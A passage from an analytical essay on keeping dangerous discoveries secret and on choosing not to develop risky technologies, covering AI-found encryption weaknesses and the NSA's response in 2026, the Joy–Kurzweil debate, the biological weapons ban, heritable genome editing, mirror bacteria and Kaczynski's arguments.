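The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent rate, which is only an illustration. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a rate from exposed conspiracies, including the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest figure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 50 people would almost certainly keep their secret for decades. He meant the figure to be generous to the conspirators, and he counted everyone who worked for the organization, most of whom would have known very little. A scientist with an exciting result and a career to build is probably much more likely to reveal a secret than an average employee of an intelligence agency. Still, a government that can choose who knows the secret, and can imprison them for revealing it, has some control over both the number of people and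 the rate.

Even if nobody leaks a secret, someone else can discover the same thing independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the method of encryption now known as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three academics in Massachusetts came up with the same method in 1977 and published it. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists to design an atomic bomb without access to classified information. They had a credible design in about three years.

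Some secrets last much longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and agreed with the NSA to keep it quiet. No one published it until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir did in 1990. The difference may be that in 1974 hardly anyone outside government was studying how to break ciphers, while several people were already thinking about public-key encryption. If so, the number of outsiders working on a problem is a better predictor of how long a secret will last than the security around it.

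Secrets can also fail in a less obvious way, called the unilateralist's curse, even when everybody in a group is responsible and means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action, such as publishing a result, and each judges whether it would do more good than harm. If publishing would be harmful, most of them will see that, but one person who is too optimistic can still publish the result. The more people there are, the larger the most optimistic error is likely to be.

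Suppose that publishing would do one unit of net harm, and that each scientist's estimate of that harm is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. A scientist acting alone has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing does good. Among five equally cautious scientists, the chance that at least one reaches this conclusion is 58 per cent, and among ten it is 82 per cent.

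The three philosophers recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give some weight to what the others in the group would do. They might take a vote, as the biosecurity board did, or each might ask how likely it is that everyone else has misjudged the matter. Joliot-Curie could have asked himself this in April 1939, though he might have concluded that the Americans were wrong. The principle assumes that the group's errors are random. If all its members share an interest in secrecy, a lone dissenter who publishes may benefit everyone else. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which any member can block an action and the most pessimistic one prevents something useful.

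### The encryption findings of 2026

All of these problems came up together in 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the US government since the summer that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

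The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and also advises Americans on how to protect themselves, then reportedly asked the companies to stop. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story that relies on two anonymous sources, says Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google had nearly stopped its own in November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first.

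VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. On 8 December the agency disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. The NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, but did not say which. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight large technology companies supported the call to move faster, and that three government bodies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

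Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses had always been there and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

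This secret may not last long. Two companies with similar tools separately found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, so a third could too. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, which outsiders can't check, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

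Another episode that autumn suggests how fast AI can uncover old secrets. The NSA had supplied the "seed" numbers behind some standard American encryption curves, published in 2000, without explaining where they came from. The employee thought to have generated them had forgotten the details and died in 2023. In October 2026 a team from Anthropic worked out how the seeds had been generated, and Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed it by reimplementing the method. Anthropic said that one of its internal models had taken less than half an hour. The puzzle was unusually convenient because anyone with the right answer could check it at once, but many mathematical secrets can be checked the same way.

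Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts some concealment but rejects abstention, two things that the reported request combined. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including delays while defenders assess a discovery and prepare for it, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give people less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can contain a mathematical discovery within one country or a handful of companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

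OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, Geo News reports. The government's case for control is strongest on disclosure, because it can see threats that the companies can't. It is weaker on research, because an American pause would not stop foreign laboratories. The same agency would also decide which weaknesses to make public and which to keep for its own spying.

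### What people cannot defend against

Encryption is a favourable case for temporary secrecy because a defence already exists. Organizations can switch to the post-quantum standards, and each month of secrecy gives them another month to do so before attackers learn what to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. In 2012, there was no comparable way to remove people's vulnerability to H5N1.

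But defenders who don't know what is wrong can't tell what to fix first. When someone finds a flaw in one company's software, they usually tell the company privately and give it a few months to fix the flaw before publishing. Millions of organizations use the affected encryption, though, and nobody could tell them all without also telling the attackers. So the NSA, like Szilard, had to persuade many people to do something expensive without telling them exactly why.

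Soghoian (2026) describes the result in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms, and the academic experts who might have explained the matter stayed quiet. People turned to rumours and hints from insiders. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries that people will now rush through upgrades without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the Y2K bug, causing important systems to go down.

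In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic had openly published other AI-discovered results, about the lattice mathematics on which the post-quantum standards rely. Outside cryptographers read the papers and within days judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Goldwasser notes that the new attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". Publication let outsiders settle the question quickly, whereas they could only guess about what was kept secret. The comparison is not quite fair, since Anthropic presumably published the results because they were harmless.

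Secrecy can also do harm that later disclosure can't undo. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. If people send sensitive messages over a weak system because nobody told them it was weak, upgrading later won't protect the messages already collected.

### How long a secret lasts, and how it gives itself away

Von Neumann, writing in 1955, thought that attempts to keep military science secret work for perhaps five years. The cases here vary widely around that figure. The neutron measurements of 1939 stayed secret for a few weeks, and the details of the bird flu papers for less than a year. GCHQ had RSA about four years before outsiders did, and IBM had its attack on ciphers about sixteen years before they did. Secrets lasted longest when few outsiders were working on the problem. AI is likely to shorten these times in mathematics,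 because a company can now run many capable AI systems on a question without hiring anyone. It should make less difference where a secret also involves skilled laboratory work or scarce materials.

A proposal to keep something secret should therefore include a plan for using the months or years gained, such as switching to stronger encryption, developing a vaccine, or negotiating controls on a material. Without such a plan, the danger will be about the same when the secret gets out as it was at the start, except that more people may be able to exploit it.

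People keeping a secret are often slow to learn that others have worked it out, since those others have no reason to tell them. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and found that American physicists had almost stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. The absence of papers had revealed that the research was important, which Breit's committee might have avoided by letting harmless papers on fission continue to appear.

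Official advice can give a secret away in much the same way. On the day the NSA told people to change their encryption, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared the new guidance with the agency's earlier recommendations. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, a kind of encryption used across much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said that a reliable source had told him the same about one of those curves. Neither man had published a method of attack and the government had confirmed nothing, but within days of the first announcement, anyone who wanted to find the weakness had a good idea where to look.

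## Choosing not to develop a technology

Choosing not to develop a technology avoids most of the ways in which secrecy fails, because nobody can leak a discovery that hasn't been made. But people also give up whatever good the technology would have done, usually before anyone has seen it do harm. Bill Joy, a founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for abstaining despite that loss.

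### Joy's argument and two replies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the newer technologies to require little besides knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Their products might also copy themselves, so an engineered germ or machine could multiply after its release, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's most extreme example came from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial bacteria tough enough to outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

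Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Emigrating to space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who went. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against robotics and genetic engineering would have similar problems and would not be ready in time. The only remaining option was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

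Joy's argument is weakest where it claims that shields against a dangerous technology would themselves be dangerous. He argues this for nanotechnology and then extends it to genetics in a couple of sentences, but many defences against germs, such as vaccines, masks and ventilation, are nothing like a swarm of nanomachines and could hardly attack the biosphere.

Joy also never specified what people should give up or how to decide. He approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, and wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, so he did not want to end genetic engineering. He was clearer about enforcement. He thought it would require verification similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Governments were still negotiating how to verify the ban on biological weapons when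 he wrote. Scientists would also have to swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy had begun to worry after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. He wrote that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because miniaturization leads to it and people pursue it in countless projects with different aims. He argued that banning the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. It would also mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop certain treatments for them.

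Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists never build a machine able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid self-copying machines from carrying their own instructions. The machines would have to get instructions from a central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil admitted that this design is impossible in ordinary biology, because every cell carries its own DNA.

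Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a software company can send out a repair overnight, while vaccinating a population takes months. He replied that people would respond far more intensely to something that could kill them, and they probably would, but only after they noticed it.

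The philosopher Max More rejected Joy's proposal more completely in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization he helped found. He called the proposal unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical and military benefits. The world had not stopped the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. More accepted that Kurzweil's narrower rules could reduce accidents among developers willing to follow them, but he expected less careful or less benevolent developers to refuse. He thought partial relinquishment would therefore disarm the responsible ones, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and learn to defend themselves.

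Whether he is right depends on whether having a technology helps anyone defend against it. Knowledge of nanotechnology might well help people stop hostile nanomachines, but owning plague bombs does not protect anyone from plague.

More also objected on moral grounds. Billions of people suffer from diseases that these technologies might cure, and he counted ageing as one of them. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued seeking knowledge and overcoming human limits above mere survival. Few people would go that far, but anyone who did would hold that view however high the estimated risk.

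### Lions and lambs

Kurzweil supported his case with a passage by Kaczynski that describes modern technology as a single system in which nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. Kurzweil agreed with this description, but he concluded that people can give up only small pieces of technology, whereas Kaczynski concluded that they must give up all of it.

Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences depend on one another so much that holding back one technology would in the long run mean stopping all progress. He also argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He had seen governments try to separate secret military science from open science, and thought that a division into useful and harmful subjects would probably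 break down within ten years.

Military secrecy needs only a short-lived division, because a few years' lead is worth having, but a ban has to last. It also has to cover the whole world, since whoever breaks it gains an advantage. Von Neumann thought that an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He also considered prohibition so contrary to the spirit of the industrial age that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. He preferred to abolish war. He could offer no complete recipe for surviving in the meantime, but wrote that it would require the human qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

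Civilian nuclear technology can also be used to make weapons. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Separating harmful uses from useful ones has worked better where governments banned a particular product or act without restricting the underlying knowledge. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army relied on them. Surgeons still use lasers, and soldiers still use them to measure distances. Von Neumann himself expected people to develop "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", and from 1967 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out North Vietnamese supply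 routes. A 1977 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, while weather research and peaceful rainmaking continued.

Von Neumann seems right that nobody can separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge, but a ban may not need to if the dangerous use involves a distinct step. However, armies gave up fairly little under these two bans, because cloud seeding had shown little military value and they had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers.

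### A method of enriching uranium

Bostrom prefers targeted abstention to a general halt. Targeted abstention partly answers von Neumann, because researchers and funders would have to avoid only a few lines of research. Besides biological weapons, Bostrom mentions forms of geoengineering that would let one person deliberately alter the climate for everyone. His best-developed example is laser isotope separation.

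Uranium suitable for bombs contains a high proportion of the isotope uranium-235, which absorbs slightly different colours of light from the much more common uranium-238. A precisely tuned laser can act on one isotope without affecting the other, so the uranium-235 can be separated and collected. The small size of a laser enrichment plant, which worries Bostrom, would also make it easier to hide. In 2000 a few South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent uranium-235, without telling international inspectors.

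Laser enrichment of uranium would be much easier to give up than any of Joy's three fields, because centrifuges already do the same job and no reactor would have to close without it. Even so, companies have gone on developing it, and weak demand has so far held them back more than caution has. In 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned US regulators to consider the risk of nuclear weapons spreading before they licensed laser enrichment plants. The regulators refused, and in 2012 they licensed one in North Carolina. The company did not build it, largely because demand for reactor fuel fell after the Fukushima accident, but in 2025 it applied to build one in Kentucky.

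### A survey of technologies left unbuilt

Von Neumann predicted that people would seldom heed advice to hold back. To check this against history, Matthijs Maas, who studied the governance of AI at Cambridge, gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, declined to develop it, or later abandoned it. He put the list online and calls it preliminary. Many cases need much more investigation, and his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective.

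In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for a legal forum, Maas gives six causes of long delays:

- Nobody noticed an opportunity. People had woven cloth for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Inventors were unsure of the law. The English neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them.
- Local culture favoured something else. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the United States after the 1900s because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine.
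- Governments decided against a technology, as Japan's rulers did with firearms.
- Officials fought among themselves, which held up India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had drawn money and equipment elsewhere. Computers suited to other kinds of AI may have delayed neural networks by decades.

Hardly any of these delays happened because anyone judged the technology too dangerous, so cases of deliberate abandonment are more relevant. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. The United States also decided against a nuclear-powered cruise missile and several kinds of missile defence in space. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, designed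 to be about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

The abandoned nuclear programmes show that a state can turn down an extremely powerful weapon, and South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs. They do not show that states can leave such a weapon uninvented, because other states kept the bomb. Some of the states that ended their programmes, such as South Korea and Taiwan, also did so under pressure from the United States, which protected them.

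Maas thinks his list probably understates how often people choose not to develop a technology. People remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, but a proposal that nobody pursued leaves only a footnote or no record at all.

An obvious objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were not much good. Teller's bomb is an example. The area a blast destroys grows only as roughly the two-thirds power of its energy. A 10-gigaton bomb has 10,000 times the energy of a one-megaton bomb but would flatten only about 460 times the area, so the same energy divided among 10,000 smaller bombs would destroy over 20 times as much. A general could therefore reject it on military grounds alone. Electric cars had heavy batteries and a short range, which probably mattered more than ideas about masculinity. Maas also lists Project West Ford, an American scheme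 to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. The United States did put needles into orbit in 1963, and communications satellites then made more of them unnecessary.

It is hard to establish why a technology was abandoned, even when it worked. Maas credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era cloud seeding, but the United States had stopped by the summer of 1972, after newspapers exposed the program and five years before the treaty.

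Maas accepts that in some cases people held back only because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He warns against assuming this in every case, because anyone determined to believe that states never hold back can always say afterwards that an abandoned weapon must have been useless. He thinks that in a few cases people did act on worries about risk, treaty obligations, their country's standing or public opinion.

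A separate project, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, applies a stricter test. It collects only cases in which someone had a large, concrete incentive and resisted it for ethical reasons or because the harm would fall mostly on others. It records how much value they gave up, which would exclude Teller's bomb. AI Impacts' related list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering and estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

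Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people worried about but built anyway. Maas's cases refute the claim that people will build whatever they can. They provide much less evidence about technologies that are both dangerous and very useful.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Joy calls this a "shining example" of relinquishment. He explains that such weapons took enormous effort to develop but were then easy for others to copy, so the United States would have been creating a threat to itself. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many officers doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. The decision was regression for the weapons the country already had and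 abstention for those it might have developed next.

Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose and quantity because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and medical research needs samples of dangerous germs. The treaty has no inspectors to check whether laboratories comply.

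The Soviet Union violated the treaty despite being one of its three official custodians. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly developed weapons. The programme, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics. Some officials in the programme assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

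In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

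This is much what More predicted, since the side that kept its promise disarmed and the other did not. But the Americans lost little by disarming. They kept their nuclear weapons and continued defensive research, and copying the Soviet weapons would have created a second arsenal to worry about. The treaty has also helped make germ warfare so disreputable that no government now admits to wanting it, though the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

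Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections would miss violations and expose drug companies' secrets. Joy had predicted this conflict between inspection and commercial secrecy a year earlier. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, partly because a nerve gas factory is easier to recognize than a flask of bacteria.

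### Heritable human genome editing

Biologists can change the DNA of a human embryo with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If the embryo becomes a child, that child can pass the change to later generations. In December 2015, after a Chinese team edited embryos that could not develop into babies, an international meeting of scientists declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

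In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which makes a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors already had a simple way to keep a father from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for very little medical benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew whether they would protect the girls. A third edited child was born the following year.

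Almost everyone in the field condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Several scientists abroad had known of the plan but did not fulfil the duty to blow the whistle that Joy had counted on.

The restraint on heritable editing continued. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 106 countries whose policies they surveyed prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. An international summit in London in 2023 called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, and in 2025 three professional societies for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo.

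With gene editing, people have separated a use they consider dangerous from safer uses of the same tool. In 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells and doesn't affect any future children. Some countries also let researchers edit embryos in the laboratory. The restricted step is putting an edited embryo into a womb, which is easy to define and usually requires a clinic.

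Holding back heritable editing has also required little sacrifice. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few of them need editing. More people could want it if it became safe enough to sell as a way to lower the risk of common conditions such as heart disease. In late 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. It said it would not start a pregnancy until the research supported it, but investors usually fund research because they expect it to be used.

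### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria seem to be the clearest case of choosing not to develop a technology, because biologists have given up the goal of making them before anyone has come close. Their proteins would be right-handed and their DNA left-handed, the reverse of natural life. Kalra, Crawford and their colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, explain that immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural handedness. Mirror bacteria might therefore escape all three and spread through the living world largely unchecked.

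Much of the world's food would also have the wrong molecular handedness for them to digest, which might keep their numbers low. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* answers that they might still multiply on scarcer nutrients because nothing would eat them, and that someone could engineer them to digest the common ones. All of this is inferred from ordinary biology, and nobody can test it directly without making the organisms.

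Until recently, some biologists thought mirror life was a worthwhile goal. In 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth almost $4 million in total to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some scientists who had worked towards mirror life later looked into the dangers, changed their minds and joined the group of 38 that published the warning in December 2024.

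The scientists' recommendations, as set out in slides from the National Academies in Washington, were fairly narrow. They said that nobody should create mirror bacteria, given what biologists now know, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary, non-mirror artificial cells should continue. They also said that scientists should study the risks openly, without taking steps towards making a mirror organism, and consider controls on the technologies that lead to one. They offered these recommendations as a starting point for discussion.

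By 2026 the proposal had wide support. Ireland quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says "pretty much everyone agrees" that mirror life is a very bad idea. The Biologist reports that those who wrote the warning did not believe anyone was still trying to create mirror bacteria. The American government, which had paid for the work in 2019, now refuses to fund it. Even so, Ireland finds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect.

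Much of the difficulty is in deciding how far researchers may go towards making a mirror cell. Chemists have already made mirror versions of some enzymes. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could produce mirror proteins for medicine far more cheaply than chemical synthesis can. But it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make, so building one would bring the organism much closer. A National Academies workshop considered how to govern such milestones. This is von Neumann's problem of separating useful technology from dangerous technology, although the useful molecules and the dangerous organism are further apart than he would have expected.

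Consensus among scientists does not bind anyone, and it may weaken as the work becomes easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that creating mirror life would still take much time and money. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government use that time to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it. It recommends starting now on whatever takes longest, such as legislation and treaties, instead of completing easier measures first. It treats medical countermeasures only as a limited fallback, which is sensible if a release would be irreversible.

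### Recognizing a danger in time

The effort to prevent mirror life has gone well so far because biologists recognized the danger before any business or army depended on the technology. In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge explained why such early recognition is rare. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people rely on it that changing course is slow and expensive.

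Forecasts of danger have a poor record. Joy thought in 2000 that machines able to assemble almost anything from molecules would probably be possible within twenty years, but they were not. Extropy Institute published More's opinion that genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but engineered pathogens are now among the threats governments take most seriously. Von Neumann expected that within a few decades energy would be as free as air and people would be able to control the climate on a large scale. Bans based on these forecasts would have targeted some of the wrong technologies.

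Ćirković proposes to improve such forecasts with a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows the inventions a player needs before reaching others. Researchers would extend the map beyond existing technology through exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They would then mark the dangerous branches, and governments could decide what to do about them. He considers this better than waiting for a threat and then putting everyone under surveillance, because it happens before anyone invents the dangerous technologies.

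He compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to despair over a broken-down car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, so the owner has no idea what is wrong. But a good mechanic can find the fault without knowing every part in detail, because mechanics know roughly how the parts work together.

The analogy overlooks that mechanics learn from seeing hundreds of similar cars fail, whereas nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by saying that experts have often declared things impossible and been wrong. He mentions Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. The example also weakens his case, because Wright could not foresee what would become of his own invention. Ćirković concedes that past errors do not prove the mapping possible, but thinks the sceptics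 should have to prove it impossible.

A good map would also be an information hazard, because it would show an attacker which branches to explore.

A less ambitious version seems workable. The biologists who warned about mirror life had in effect mapped one branch, since they knew which components a mirror cell would need and roughly which were missing. People who know a field well can probably do this for inventions ten or twenty years away. Such mapping wouldn't help with a danger like Bostrom's easy nukes, which comes from a single unexpected idea.

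### Conditions that favour restraint

Maas finds that states and companies in his cases gave up a technology more easily when it would take a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. They also gave it up more easily when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the idea. He finds these conditions weaker or missing for AI. The table adds several more conditions that mattered in the three cases above.

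| Condition | Biological weapons | Heritable genome editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognized the danger early | No, armies already had the weapons | Yes, before the first births | Yes, probably ten years or more ahead |
| The forbidden step is distinct | No, it depends on purpose and quantity | Yes, starting a pregnancy | Yes for the organism, less so for its parts |
| People can get most of the benefit another way | Yes, from other weapons | Yes, by testing embryos | Yes, from mirror molecules |
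| There is little profit along the way | Yes for weapons, no for the equipment | Less and less | No, if mirror medicines succeed |
| Few people are able to do it | Fewer in 1972 than now | No, many clinics have most of the skills | Yes, for now |
| Outsiders can detect a violation | Rarely | Often, but only after a birth | Unknown |
| Holding back leaves nobody defenceless | Yes, defensive research can continue | Yes | Yes, having the bacteria would not protect anyone |

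Someone judging a proposal for abstention can check it against the same conditions, but should not just count how many it meets. Laser enrichment meets several, yet a company still wants to build the plant.

How well a ban has to work also depends on how much harm a single violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, but the ban could still work afterwards. The Soviet programme lasted for years without causing a pandemic, partly through luck. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the 38 scientists fear, one laboratory that ignored a ban could do irreversible harm. The ban would then have failed even if it had worked as well as the one on heritable editing, which had a single known violator in its first decade.

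## Returning to simpler technology

Abstention comes too late for a technology that people already have. Anyone who thinks today's technology is too dangerous, or that it will lead to something worse whatever people decide, has to ask people to give up things they use every day. Theodore Kaczynski, the primitivist writer John Zerzan and the physicist Willard Wells each saw some good in losing industrial civilization, but their reasons differ so much that an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

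### Kaczynski's single system

Kaczynski was a mathematician who left a post at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in Montana. From 1978 to 1995 he mailed bombs to scientists and leaders of technology companies, killing three people and wounding 23, as Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he threatened more killings if nobody published it. His relatives recognized the way he argued and went to the police. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

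The manifesto is mainly about freedom, not survival. Kaczynski argued that people must keep or give up technology as a whole, a view Kurzweil partly shared. Kaczynski's example was medicine, since advanced treatment requires expensive equipment, progress in chemistry, physics and computing, and an economy rich enough to pay for them. He also thought that technology stops being optional, as when cities spread out after the arrival of cars until most people had to drive. In his view, people accept each invention because it looks useful by itself, but together the inventions leave them dependent on organizations they can't influence. He expected laws restricting technology to fail because every law eventually lapses, while the technology stays available.

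The medical example supports his argument less than he wanted. Hospitals need a chemical industry, but that industry can exist without making nerve gas. People have also given up blinding lasers while keeping surgical ones. His point about time is harder to answer, because a ban has to hold every year, and the one on heritable gene editing has lasted only about a decade.

Moen mainly objects that Kaczynski counted only the harms of technology. Life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks partly to fertilizer, sewers, clean water, antibiotics and vaccines. Kaczynski admitted that disease threatened people before industrialization, but wrote that they could accept it stoically, since it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today couldn't be equally stoic about bureaucracy or dull office work.

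Extinction became important in Kaczynski's later writing. *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) describes "self-propagating systems", such as organisms and powerful human groups, which tend to promote their own survival and spread. He argued that groups that seize short-term advantages outcompete those that use resources to prepare for rare disasters. In his view, fast transport and communication leave a few such groups competing worldwide, and a breakdown in one place then spreads everywhere. He expected this process to kill almost all complex life, so he wanted civilization to collapse sooner, while some people could still survive it.

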